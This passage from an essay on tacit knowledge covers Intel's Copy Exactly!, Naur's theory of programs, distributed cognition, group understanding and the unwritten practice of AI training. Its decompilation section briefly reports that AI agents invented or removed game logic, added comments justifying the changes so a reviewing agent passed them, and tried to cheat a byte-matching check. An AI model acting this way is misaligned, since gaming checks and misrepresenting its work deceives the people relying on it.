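If the sites differed at any level, the engineers had to find out why. They could not just adjust some other setting until the results matched, because that might disrupt something nobody was measuring.

Intel held that a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line might produce the same pressure under ideal conditions, but that only an identical line would be sure to behave the same way as it aged or as conditions varied. The company had already seen the length of a cooling hose have a catastrophic effect, and as chips became finer, even barometric pressure began to matter. The laser builders needed to know which differences they could safely ignore, but engineers who follow Copy Exactly! largely avoid that judgement because they copy almost everything.

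Copying also makes faults easier to trace. If two factories differ in n ways, and any combination of those differences could be causing a fault, the number of possible causes is

2ⁿ − 1

If a copy differs from the original in two ways, a fault could come from either difference or from both together, which makes three possibilities. With twenty differences, there are more than a million. During an early transfer, Intel's engineers found a subtle flaw in the fine metal lines on the chips. They had only two possible causes to check, and within a week they used a simple experiment to trace the flaw to a typing error in a recipe.

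Intel reported that new factories now matched the development site's yield from the start. The company also began managing the sites jointly at around the same time, so copying may not fully explain the improvement.

The method has drawbacks. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel leader recalled telling 21 colleagues that they could vote on the policy, but that he had 22 votes. He said it frustrated many employees, who wanted to tune their own factories. Anyone with an improvement had to introduce it at every site at once. According to WikiChip, a reference site about chips, suppliers can't modify a part once Intel has approved it. Some of the copying is probably unnecessary. The factories have the same paint and tiles, although Intel's engineers warned against spending money on matching things that don't affect the process. But identifying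 those things takes some of the understanding that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

Copy Exactly! also involves personal contact. Engineers from both sites inspect both production lines. When the battery maker A123 Systems used a similar strategy to reproduce its South Korean operations in the United States, Korean engineers who knew the process helped, according to the *Copy Exactly!* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The method also needs a working original, and it can't produce the next generation of chips. Intel's engineers advised against using it while a process was still in development.

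### Building the skill into a machine

PCR, the technique for copying DNA that once depended on a gifted technician in each laboratory, became routine in a different way. Heat separates the two strands of the DNA, cooling lets short starter pieces attach to them, and an enzyme then builds the missing halves. If the enzyme copies a fraction e of the DNA in each cycle, n cycles multiply the original amount by

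(1 + e)ⁿ

Thirty perfect cycles turn one molecule into about a billion. If each cycle copies only 80% of the molecules (e = 0.8), thirty cycles produce only about 45 million. Small lapses in handling can therefore compound into a large loss, which may be one reason the right technician mattered so much.

A machine that changes the temperature on schedule takes over much of this work. Its users still have to choose the starter pieces and keep stray DNA out of the tubes. But Dennis points out that they need training on their laboratory's machine, not an apprenticeship with Kary Mullis, who invented the technique. He describes a similar change in particle accelerators, which companies can now buy. In the 1930s, physicists often couldn't build a cyclotron, an early accelerator, without one of Ernest Lawrence's students from Berkeley, even though Lawrence's group had published many papers. The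 physicist Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work.

Intel's engineers copied details because they didn't know which ones mattered, but somebody had to work out which details of PCR mattered before a machine could control them. Users of a PCR machine rely on its manufacturer for that knowledge, which is reasonable as long as they want what the machine does and can buy another when it breaks. This arrangement works less well for a firm that needs its only program for running the business to do something new.

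### Naur's theory of programs

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' "theory" of the program, and that the program's text is secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from Ryle. People who have a theory can do something well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Having a theory is therefore close to understanding in the sense used here.

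According to Naur, programmers who hold the theory can do three things that others can't do from the documents. They can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside it, and why that part is the way it is. They can also find a good way to change the program, because they see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. For example, a programmer asked to add unpaid leave to a payroll program might notice that the program can treat it as a kind of part-time work.

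Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code that a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler for one programming language, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave them the full program text with notes, lengthy written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Yet group A saw at once that several of group B's major proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities the compiler already had, and relied on patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Group A suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

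The laser builders' articles left out the short lead, but group B's documents had discussed those facilities at length. Group B had the relevant facts and still didn't see that they applied, so more documentation might not have helped them.

Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the compiler's original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless. The programmers' ignorance of the theory could explain this, but so could deadline pressure over those years, and Naur doesn't try to distinguish between the two explanations.

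He also describes a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since the design stage, and they couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. The customers' programmers had the documents and full guidance, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the original programmers cleared up easily.

Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A computer may still run the program, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Newcomers can keep a program alive by working closely with people who already have the theory. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to revive a dead program from documents alone, and says a new team should usually discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

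His reason is that the resemblance between a new demand and an old one can't be expressed as rules, just as the resemblance between two faces can't. This is a good reason to doubt that any document could contain the whole theory, but it doesn't show that newcomers can't build a good theory by studying the program. Naur almost concedes this when he calls revival costly and warns that the revived theory may differ from the original. Perhaps he only means that nobody can be sure of recovering the *same* theory, which is a plausible but much weaker claim. Computers have learned to recognise faces since 1985, so a skill that nobody can write down as rules need not be unique to people.

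### A rocket engine from a museum

NASA's engineers faced a similar problem with the F-1, the engine that launched the Saturn V moon rocket. NASA launched 65 F-1s, the last in 1973. Forty years later, it was interested in engines of that size again, but nobody at its Marshall Space Flight Center had real experience with such large kerosene engines, according to an Ars Technica article quoted on the blog Bayou Renaissance Man (2013).

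The design documents are still on file, although people sometimes say that NASA lost them. They don't fully describe the engines, because the original engineers worked under great time pressure and improved each part by building it, testing it and changing it. Workers also built each engine by hand, and each reportedly had quirks that nobody wrote down.

The engineers therefore studied the engines themselves. NASA's *F-1 Engine Refurbishing* describes two engineers removing parts from an F-1. *Blast from the Past* (2013), a Space.com article, reports that the engineers recovered components from museums and displays, and that in January 2013 they fired a gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel pumps, for 20 seconds. They had scanned the generator to make new three-dimensional drawings and, according to *Blast from the Past*, used lasers to build up metal parts for the test.

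This is a partial revival of the kind Naur thought very difficult. People who had never worked on the F-1 learned enough from old parts, records and tests to run one component and consider cheaper ways of making it. They did not have to build a complete new engine, so the tests don't show how much trouble the unrecorded quirks would have caused.

### Rebuilding games from machine code

Fans of old video games have attempted many revivals with even less information. Companies normally keep a game's source code and sell only the machine code, which lacks the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose. In *matching decompilation*, volunteers write new source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game. A medium-sized game used to take several people years.

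AI agents have made decompilation much faster. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* listed GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo among the projects that had reached major milestones within a few weeks in autumn 2026. It attributes this progress partly to better tools and to five or six years of earlier volunteer work, which agents were often just finishing. The task also suits agents because they can check their work against the original game for hours without supervision.

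In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, the programmer Maurice Heumann (2026) describes what happened when he and some collaborators set agents to rebuild a first-person shooter without such a check. After a month the agents had covered about 80 per cent of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong. The agents had invented some logic, removed other logic and replaced a simple look-up in memory with a far slower one. An agent assigned to review the code let many of these changes through because the agents that wrote them had added comments justifying them.

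Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the agents first tried to cheat the comparison, but by October 2026 the project had 99 per cent of the game's functions in place, and 83 per cent of them matched byte for byte. Heumann said the game was fully playable.

These projects count against a strict reading of Naur. The volunteers usually have neither the original programmers nor their documents, but people use finished decompilations to add widescreen displays, higher frame rates and new content. If a program is dead when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change, these games are alive again. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics had hoped Naur would say that a program's own structure bears out a theory, and was disappointed that he located the theory only in programmers'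 minds. The games suggest that the structure does preserve a good deal of the theory. Still, they are an easy case, because an old game doesn't have to keep up with a changing business as a payroll program does.

Recovering working source code doesn't recover all the reasons for it. Many different source texts compile to the same bytes, and *The Community Aspect of Decompilation Has Been Broken* (Moyse, 2026) quotes a complaint about AI-written code that matches the original bytes but that nobody could believe the original developers wrote. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis looks for code that a programmer of the period could plausibly have written. He finds that this helps, because later functions then share the same structures.

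A careful reader can infer some reasons from code like that, such as an odd arrangement that saves memory. But the reader can't tell from the machine code that a designer simply liked the height of a jump, or that a better idea was dropped to meet a deadline. The byte-for-byte check can't test the comments, because the compiler discards them. An agent's explanation of a function may be as improvised as the pupil's theory of evaporation, even when the function passes the check.

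Researchers could test Naur's claim more directly by asking newcomers to change a rebuilt game as extensively as group B changed the compiler, then having the original programmers judge whether the changes fit the design.

### The volunteers

On 15 October 2026 the creator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked hundreds of decompilation projects, announced that it was "sunsetting". Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported this for 404 Media as a closure caused by AI. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* reports more narrowly that the site closed its main index and stopped taking new projects but still tracks existing ones. Encounter, the hobbyist who created the site, said AI was not itself the problem and could speed up the work considerably with guidance and review.

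Encounter objected to people who copied unfinished projects and had AI complete them while giving little or nothing back. Others rushed out barely working versions for new machines. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter says that anyone with an AI subscription can now make a basic version that runs but can't take new features. Such a version closely resembles Naur's dead program. The volunteers had always said that decompilation was mainly research into how the games worked.

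The site's progress bars were meant to motivate people, but Encounter said they had turned the work into "a hollow numbers game". When volunteers had to work out every function by hand, the percentage was also a rough measure of how much somebody had learned about the game. Agents can now raise it without anybody learning anything. This doesn't hurt players who only want the game on a new computer, but the volunteers lose much of what they were working for. They had also built up shared knowledge of the games and compilers, and if they drift away, fewer people will be able to explain the source code that remains. Encounter's statement is only one person's view of a large hobby, though, and Encounter also said that the new attention had brought in some sincere contributors.

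## Can understanding belong to a group and its tools rather than to a person?

People who decompile a large game can split up the work, and together they may be able to explain the whole game even if none of them could do so alone. We often talk about teams this way, as when we say that a laboratory understands a virus. Taken literally, such remarks mean that a group can understand something that none of its members understands.

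Psychologists normally study how one person remembers or calculates. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied how a whole crew and its equipment do these things together. A practical advantage of this approach, called distributed cognition, is that an observer can watch pilots pass numbers around a cockpit but can't watch a memory form in somebody's head.

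### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Engineers design an airliner's wings for fast flight. Before landing, the crew slow down in stages and extend slats at the front of the wings and flaps at the back, so that the wings can hold the aircraft up at lower speeds. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, and an aircraft that flies much slower than that may stall and lose height. But extending the flaps at high speed puts a heavy load on them, so the crew have to match each setting to a fairly precise speed. A heavier aircraft also has to fly faster. For a given setting, the minimum speed V grows with the square root of the weight W:

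V ∝ √W

Hutchins follows these speeds through the cockpit of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. One pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the checklists and the flap lever.

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the crew are not too busy, the second pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display. In Hutchins's example it is 121,600 pounds.
2. The second pilot opens a booklet of cards at the page for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card gives 227 knots as the minimum speed with nothing extended, 177 with slats only, 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and 128 as the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees.
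3. The second pilot reads the speeds aloud and the flying pilot repeats them. Each pilot then slides four small markers, known as speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial.
4. As the aircraft slows, the needle approaches the first marker. The flying pilot calls for the next flap setting, and the second pilot checks the speed and moves the lever.
5. On the final approach, each pilot compares the markers on both dials with the card and confirms aloud that they match. At 500 feet, the second pilot calls out the height, the rate of descent, and how far the speed is from the target.

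Ten or fifteen minutes may pass between setting the markers and using them. Neither pilot has to keep the number 152 in mind, or even read it off the dial later, because they only need to see that the needle is close to a marker. They do have to remember which flap setting goes with which marker.

The markers replace a task that needs memory with an easier one, judging whether two objects are close together. People usually call them memory aids, but Hutchins disagrees because they don't improve anyone's memory. In his view, the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds.

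A fifth, orange marker shows the target speed, and its base covers about ten knots on the dial. If the needle points to any part of the base, the aircraft is within five knots of the target, and the second pilot doesn't need to say anything. Nobody seems to have planned for the base to match that range. An engineer who wrote the specification for a similar dial on a Boeing airliner told Hutchins that the specification didn't state the width of the base.

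The second pilot may open the booklet at the wrong page or swap two digits when reading a speed, and an interruption can make either pilot forget a number before setting the marker. The crew have a good chance of catching these mistakes because the speeds are on the card and on two dials, and both pilots have said them aloud.

A wrong weight is more dangerous because it affects every copy of the speed. A crew who used the card for 112,000 pounds by mistake would try to land at about 123 knots instead of 128. The markers would match the card, and the second pilot would report that the speed was on target. They could still notice that the weight on the card differed from the weight on the display a few inches away. If the display were wrong, comparing the copies wouldn't help, though an experienced pilot might think 123 knots seemed slow for such a full aircraft.

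Hutchins based his account on an airline's manual and more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit. He never saw a crew fail to work out and set the speeds. But he describes a tidied-up version of the procedure and doesn't count how often the checks caught a mistake, so he gives better evidence of how the system works than of how reliable it is.

### Does a system that computes also understand?

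The MD-80's cockpit may remember its speeds, but to understand them it would also have to be able to explain them. Nothing on the card or the dials shows why 152 knots is safe. The pilots know something about stalls, and the engineers who calculated the speeds knew much more, but the engineers are not on board. With the card, a crew can use the results of the engineers' understanding without sharing it, much as a biologist can with a PCR machine.

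A group can also produce a clever result that nobody intended. People who cross a university lawn tend to follow trails already worn in the grass. Under the right conditions, the trails settle into a network that connects the buildings using close to the shortest possible total length of path. Finding such a network is a hard problem in mathematics, and some researchers count the trails as a group's solution to it. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig disagrees in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* because nobody set out to solve a problem. Either way, the walkers couldn't explain, separately or together, why the network is so short.

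### Can a tool be part of somebody's mind?

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that tools can be part of a person's mind. They say that when part of the world does a job we would count as thinking if it happened in someone's head, it is part of that person's thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Players turn a shape on the screen partly to find out whether it will fit. Choosing and pressing the button to turn it takes about 0.3 seconds, while turning the shape in the mind takes about a second.

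Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Another person, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, because his notebook does what her memory does. They require that the notebook be reliably available when he needs it.

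*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the extended mind, a thesis about when a tool belongs to one person's thinking, from distributed cognition, which concerns how people and tools coordinate their work. A pilot's airspeed dial could therefore be part of a distributed process without being part of the pilot's mind.

The philosophers Adams and Aizawa object that supporters of the extended mind don't say what makes a process cognitive. As Ludwig reports, they argue that if every process that contributes to intelligent behaviour counts, the thesis only relabels known facts. Many chemical processes in the brain contribute to intelligent behaviour, and it would be odd to call all of them thinking. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts the extended mind with embedded cognition, a more cautious view. Its supporters accept that people rely heavily on tools but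 deny that the tools are literally parts of their minds.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto's belief, it's not clear that the same holds for understanding. Suppose Otto copies a correct explanation of stalling into his notebook. He can read it out to anyone who asks, but few people would say he understood stalling if he couldn't work out what would happen to a heavier aircraft.

A generative AI system is harder to judge because it can answer a question about the heavier aircraft too. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) coins "midtended" for hybrid work that falls between a person's own intended creation and an extended process. Otto could explain stalling much better with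 generative AI than with a notebook, but it might be hard to tell how much of the explanation he could follow.

### Three engineers and a pumping station

An invented example makes the theories of group understanding easier to compare. A pumping station shuts down on some winter mornings because an electrical breaker trips, and three engineers each understand one part of the fault.

- The mechanical engineer knows that cold thickens the oil in the gearboxes. A pump that normally draws 40 amps therefore draws 55 on a freezing morning, until the oil warms up.
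- The software engineer knows that the control program starts one pump if the water tank is more than half full, and both pumps if it isn't.
- The electrical engineer knows that the breaker trips if the pumps together draw more than 100 amps.

The breaker holds when one pump runs on a freezing morning and draws 55 amps, or when two run on a mild morning and draw 80. It trips when two pumps run on a freezing morning, because together they draw 110 amps.

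The engineers work different shifts and have never discussed the fault. Each of them has added a section to a shared worksheet, which takes the forecast temperature and the level of the tank and shows whether the breaker will trip. They trust one another's sections but have not read them. (With a fault this simple, anyone who read all three sections would understand it, so suppose that the sections are long and technical.)

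### What most members have, or something more?

Boyd (2021), in *Group Understanding*, starts from another of Hutchins's cases, the navy ship USS Palau. After a serious malfunction, the crew brought the ship safely to anchor, which Hutchins concluded nobody on the bridge could have done alone. Boyd thinks that if a group can act like this, explain what it did, and apply it to new problems, we have some reason to say that the group understands.

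According to Boyd, understanding something requires correctly representing it and the reasons for it, and grasping how the two are connected. People who grasp an explanation can, for example, put it in their own words or apply it to a similar case.

He considers two accounts of what it takes for a group to understand something. On the first, which he calls deflationary, a group understands something if all or most of its members do. On this account, the three engineers don't understand the whole fault as a group, because none of them understands all of it.

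Boyd thinks this account gets other cases wrong. He imagines two historians, one who blames the fall of Rome on barbarian invasions and one who blames it on corruption. In his story either cause would have been enough, so each historian understands something about why Rome fell. But the two would disagree if someone asked them for an explanation, so Boyd denies that they understand it as a group. It also matters how we combine the members' beliefs. Suppose a full explanation needs two reasons, and one member of a group accepts only the first, another only the second, and a third accepts both. A majority accepts each reason, but only one member accepts the full explanation, so the group accepts it only if we count votes on each reason separately.

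On Boyd's second account, which he calls inflationary, a group's understanding does not depend only on whether its members understand. He prefers this account, but it faces what he calls the problem of distributed grasping. A group could store all the parts of an explanation, but it is hard to see how the group could grasp the connections between them if no member does.

Boyd begins his answer with people pulling a drowning man out of a river. None of them could hold the rope alone, but together they have a firm grip on it. He suggests that a group can grasp an explanation in a similar way if its members rely on one another and recognise that they share a goal none of them could reach alone. If one student does a whole group project, only that student grasps it.

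Boyd compares two car repair shops with equally good specialists. At one, the mechanics trust each other and know what each of them can do. At the other, they work separately and keep rechecking each other's work. A car comes in with a noise caused by a combination of brake and wheel alignment problems. Either shop would get rid of the noise, but Boyd thinks only the first could work out the cause and tell the owner.

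This standard seems too generous. By it, the engineers probably do understand the fault as a group, since they knowingly rely on one another to predict it, but they could trust each other completely for years and still never put the three parts together. Talking to each other helps the mechanics find the cause of the noise, and afterwards at least one of them may well understand the whole problem.

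Boyd discusses a similar objection, that a group may only *produce* understanding. Suppose the manager of the pumping station asks why it keeps shutting down. Each engineer gives her a part of the answer and she puts the parts together. She now understands the fault, but it doesn't follow that the team already did. Boyd replies that in his repair shop nobody understands the whole job, so any understanding of it must belong to the group. This reply assumes that the understanding exists before anyone has put the parts together. It is more plausible for something like an airliner, which may be too complicated for any manager to understand.

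### Does the group have to believe it?

Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, gives a different argument that a group can understand something its members don't. On her account, people understand a phenomenon if they have good reason to endorse a theory, model or other device that gives them accurate information about it, and can follow that theory or model themselves.

In Malfatti's main example, a school asks its science teachers to answer pupils' questions about climate change. The teachers all privately deny that humans are causing it. They study the theory anyway and agree that, as a group, they will present it as the best available account. Any of them can explain the theory and work out its consequences. Malfatti says the group understands climate change because it endorses the theory, but that no individual teacher understands it, because none of them endorses the theory.

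This shows at most that a group can be committed to a theory that its members reject. If understanding means being able to explain, predict and repair, the teachers already have much of it individually, whatever they believe. Malfatti acknowledges in a note that the group can follow the theory only because each teacher can. She suggests changing the example so that the group can do things its members can't do alone, as Boyd does. The pumping station is already such a case, but we can't tell from her example whether the engineers understand the fault, because none of them can follow the whole explanation.

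### Group performance without a group mind

Ludwig accepts that groups can do things their members can't do alone, but denies that this shows a group has a mind. If several people say "We lifted the piano", they mean that the piano went up and that each of them helped make that happen. They don't mean that there was another lifter besides themselves. Ludwig thinks "We solved the problem" works the same way.

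Some groups can assemble a radio even though no member knows all the steps. Some people credit such a group with a memory of its own, because its members also know who knows what and when to ask them. Ludwig replies that the members' knowledge already explains how the radio gets built, so a group memory would add nothing. He also imagines three people who together solve a problem by working on it one after another, each for a lifetime. They were never all alive at the same time, so it is hard to believe that the group was ever thinking about the problem.

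Ludwig doesn't claim that a group mind is impossible, only that these examples provide no evidence of one. This is convincing. The pumping station has three people and a worksheet, and we don't need to posit a fourth thinker to explain how they deal with the fault. But the members of a team can together explain, predict and repair a fault without the team having a mind of its own. Ludwig would probably say that this is group understanding only in a trivial sense, but it would matter to a water company whose mechanical engineer was about to retire, because the team might lose that ability.

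In *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, Khalifa and Goldberg defend what they call fictionalism, the view that we should treat "the scientific community understands hunger's effects on aggression" as loose talk. They take it to mean that at least one scientist understands those effects, partly thanks to the community, and has published or otherwise shared the explanation in the way the community expects. By this standard, it makes sense to say that astronomers understood the planets' orbits in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory, even though most of them rejected it.

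They show how much an individual's understanding can depend on other people. In a review article on aggression, one paragraph about hunger relies on twelve papers by 67 co-authors, yet a reader can take in the whole explanation. They treat instruments the same way. If a thermometer automatically posts a liquid's temperature on a website that nobody visits, the laboratory team doesn't know the temperature. Similarly, if software discovers causes and publishes them automatically, scientists are in a position to understand the result, but nobody understands it until somebody takes it in.

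Khalifa and Goldberg discuss only whole scientific communities and leave open whether their view applies to a laboratory or other small group. If it also applies to the pumping station, the team doesn't understand the fault until one of the engineers, or the manager, has put the three parts together. This seems closer than Boyd's view to how people would normally describe the case. It is less helpful when no single person could ever take in the whole explanation, because then no team would count as understanding it, however well its members worked together.

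### Taking away a person or a tool

Clark and Chalmers support their thesis by pointing out that a system becomes less competent when it loses an external part, such as a tool, just as it would if it lost part of its brain.

| What goes | Can those who remain explain the fault? | Can they predict it? | Can they repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, if they put their parts together | Yes | Yes, by starting the second pump after the first has warmed up (40 + 55 = 95 amps) |
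| The mechanical engineer | Not why the cold matters | Yes, until someone changes the pumps or the oil | Crudely, by never starting both pumps in freezing weather |
| The software engineer | Not why both pumps start | Yes, until someone changes the program | Yes, by heating the oil (40 + 40 = 80 amps) |
| The electrical engineer | Not why the breaker has that limit | Yes, until someone changes the breaker | Yes, by starting the pumps one after the other |
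| The worksheet | Yes, if they talk to each other | Yes, but more slowly | Yes |
| All three engineers | Only by working through the worksheet | Yes, until something changes | Probably only by trial and error |

A loss of competence shows that the system depended on the missing part, but not that the part understood anything, since the engineers would also do worse with the lights off. It is more useful to look at which abilities disappear and whether the remaining people can rebuild them. Without the worksheet, the engineers would have to telephone each other and might understand the fault better as a result. Without the mechanical engineer, the other two could still predict the fault but couldn't say how a new gearbox would affect it.

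New staff with only the worksheet would predict the fault as accurately as before, as long as nothing changed. If somebody then fitted better gearboxes, so that each pump drew only 45 amps in the cold, two pumps would draw 90 amps and the breaker would hold, but the worksheet would still predict a shutdown. Correct predictions about an unchanged system are therefore weak evidence that anyone understands it. The same test would work if one of the three engineers were an AI agent.

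Replacing people can reveal a kind of knowledge that removing them doesn't, namely knowing whom to ask for what. In research that Ludwig discusses, groups whose members had trained together did better than groups whose members had learned the parts of the task separately. The separately trained members had the necessary skills but presumably lacked this knowledge, which Sims called transactional knowledge in his work on weapons laboratories. It is knowledge about the group, but each member can carry some of it. It differs from Collins's collective tacit knowledge, where the members of a society all absorb much the same customs instead of learning different parts of a job.

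*Distributed Cognition* (2000), by Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, describes how aircraft manufacturers unintentionally ran a version of the removal test when they replaced the round airspeed dial with a digital display known as a speed tape. The tape showed the speed, which was the dial's official purpose, but it lacked features that pilots had used to judge speeds by position. The designers of a later Boeing, the 737-700, put a copy of the old dial on a screen. Hollan and his colleagues thought this was probably better than the tapes, but they suspected that the designers had copied the whole dial because they had no good way to find out which of its features the pilots needed.

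## How much of training a frontier AI model is unwritten practice?

Nobody has directly measured how much of the practice of training AI models is unwritten. It isn't clear what unit to use, since hours of work, money and the number of separate facts would all give different answers. The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them, so most of the indirect evidence comes from smaller projects that publish nearly everything.

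Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, including what went wrong. Marin, an open research project, publishes logs of its runs and has written a frank account of training a model with 32 billion weights. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, along with a long report, *Olmo 3* (2025). Meta published the logbook of its OPT model in 2022, but methods have changed a good deal since. All these models are much smaller than the strongest commercial ones. A larger run may have faults that never appear in a small one, and a commercial team has more reason to keep secrets.

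### What teams record and what they leave to judgment

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* measures how badly it does this:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Before a large run in 2026, Marin publicly predicted a final loss of 2.252, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 10.5 per cent for the correct token. The final loss was lower than predicted, as Liang reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). People can therefore forecast the loss of at least some runs quite well from written formulas, but the rest of the work is less systematic.

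Open teams usually record which collections of text they used and in what proportions. Hugging Face trained the first stage of SmolLM3 on 75 per cent English web text, 12 per cent text in other languages, 10 per cent code and 3 per cent mathematics. It chose these proportions largely through trial runs. A published paper had recommended 25 per cent code, but when Hugging Face tried that, the model got noticeably worse at tests in English. In the company's earlier projects, automatic ways of choosing the proportions had done no better than careful manual tests. Someone who has only the final proportions can copy the 10 per cent code but can't tell whether it would suit a larger model. Many developers keep even the proportions secret. The Marin team says it doesn't know those used for Qwen or Gemma, although anyone can download the models' weights.

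A model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and its settings are easier to record, because they must be in a file before the run can start. The reasons for these choices may be thin. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* says of z-loss, a penalty that discourages extreme output scores, "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." A better reason, given in Marin's account of the 32-billion-weight model, is that z-loss had stopped a harmful kind of growth late in the training of a smaller model.

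The code that spreads a run over many processors is also an exact record, but it can contain faults that nobody has noticed. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 processors for nearly a month, and within hours of the launch the speed collapsed. The team saw that the disks were slow at the same moments. The 24 terabytes of training data had overfilled the shared storage, which was removing files in the middle of the run. They moved the data to each machine's own disks, but sharp drops in speed continued. They could reproduce the drops on any single machine, which ruled out broken hardware, and found that the drops got worse as the planned number of steps increased. The program that fed data to the model was building an index that grew with every step, and the trial runs had been too short to reveal this. (Where the playbook prints the settings for this test, it seems to swap the labels of the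 long and short runs. An experienced reader would probably notice.)

The most expensive fault in training SmolLM3 appeared after about a trillion tokens. The loss looked fine, but the model was doing worse on tests than its predecessor, which was about half the size, had done at the same stage. The team had already tested nearly every other difference between the two models, so they suspected the code that split the new one across two processors. They trained a small model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. Both halves had started from the same random numbers instead of different ones. The team fixed this with a few lines of code within a day of noticing the problem, and restarted the run.

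Some of this work is now automatic. Marin used processors that other users could reclaim at any time, and *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that recovering from these interruptions took almost no human effort.

During a training run, a program can record the loss at every step, but a person still has to interpret the changes. The Hugging Face team noticed that SmolLM3's loss looked noisier than before, which reminded them of a bug from years earlier. That bug had shuffled the documents but not the sequences within a batch, and the new program turned out to have a similar fault. Remembering past problems like this is probably much of what people mean by experience.

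Marin had trouble with shuffling too. Its program decided where to place example x out of N examples with the formula

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

which uses every example once. But if a is very small, examples that start close together stay close together, so the model may see a long stretch of similar text. Late in the run, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate test text did not change. The team inferred that the data had shifted and the model was healthy, and switched to a better shuffle.

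Later training stages, which turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, involve more trial and error. *Olmo 3* says that the theory is less developed here, so the team repeats each stage with different settings. It also reports that the team used "vibe tests", sets of questions that people put to the model to see how it behaves, to help choose final versions. Another team with the same questions might prefer a different version.

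Evaluation scores can look objective and still mislead. When the Olmo team added special markers for the turns of a conversation to its training data, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The model had started putting the markers in its answers, so the scoring program mostly couldn't read them. Marin's model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K because its training data included the test questions, which would normally raise the score. The copied questions were in a different format from the one the test used, and the model then did poorly on the usual format. Marin had already changed its code to leave out the file with the questions, so anyone checking only the code would have thought the data was clean, but an old copy of the file was still on the cluster.

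Lewis Tunstall, who leads Hugging Face's work on later training stages, says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. The playbook shows that people can write down many of them. But it can contain only what its authors noticed and could put into words, so readers can't tell from it how much is missing.

### Can other teams reproduce published methods?

The Olmo team ran a useful test of this when it needed versions of SwallowMath and SwallowCode with fewer licence restrictions. These are two published collections of text that an AI model had rewritten. The team followed the published procedures but used a different AI model to do the rewriting. *Olmo 3* compares the results in short training trials.

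| Collection | Test | Gain from the original | Gain from the rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 24.5 points | 27.4 points |
| Code, 5 billion tokens | HumanEval (programming) | 10.3 points | 5.0 points |

The mathematics procedure transferred well, although the rebuilt collection was also larger. The code version gave only half the original gain, but 12.5 billion tokens of it still added 13.5 points. An omitted detail might explain the weaker result, or the new model might have been worse at rewriting code.

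Published methods may also need repairs before they work well. The Olmo team made seven changes to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method in which a model tries the same problem several times and learns from its better attempts. The original method scores an attempt with reward r by

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If only one attempt is right, dividing by the standard deviation makes its score about three times larger, from 0.875 to 2.65. If four are right, the division only doubles their scores, from 0.5 to 1. The method therefore gives extra weight to problems that are much too hard or much too easy, and the Olmo team removed the division. But it took this change and most of the others from later papers. A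 team with only the original paper would have missed them, whereas a team that followed the literature could have found them without meeting anybody.

Some omissions look more like ignorance. *Loss Spikes with NoPE Positional Embedding* describes four models with 1 billion weights that a user trained. Two had no built-in information about word order, and both had a jump in loss and never recovered. The original paper on this design shows no such jumps, perhaps because its models were very small. The user asks whether the problem is well known, the kind of question laser builders used to settle by telephone.

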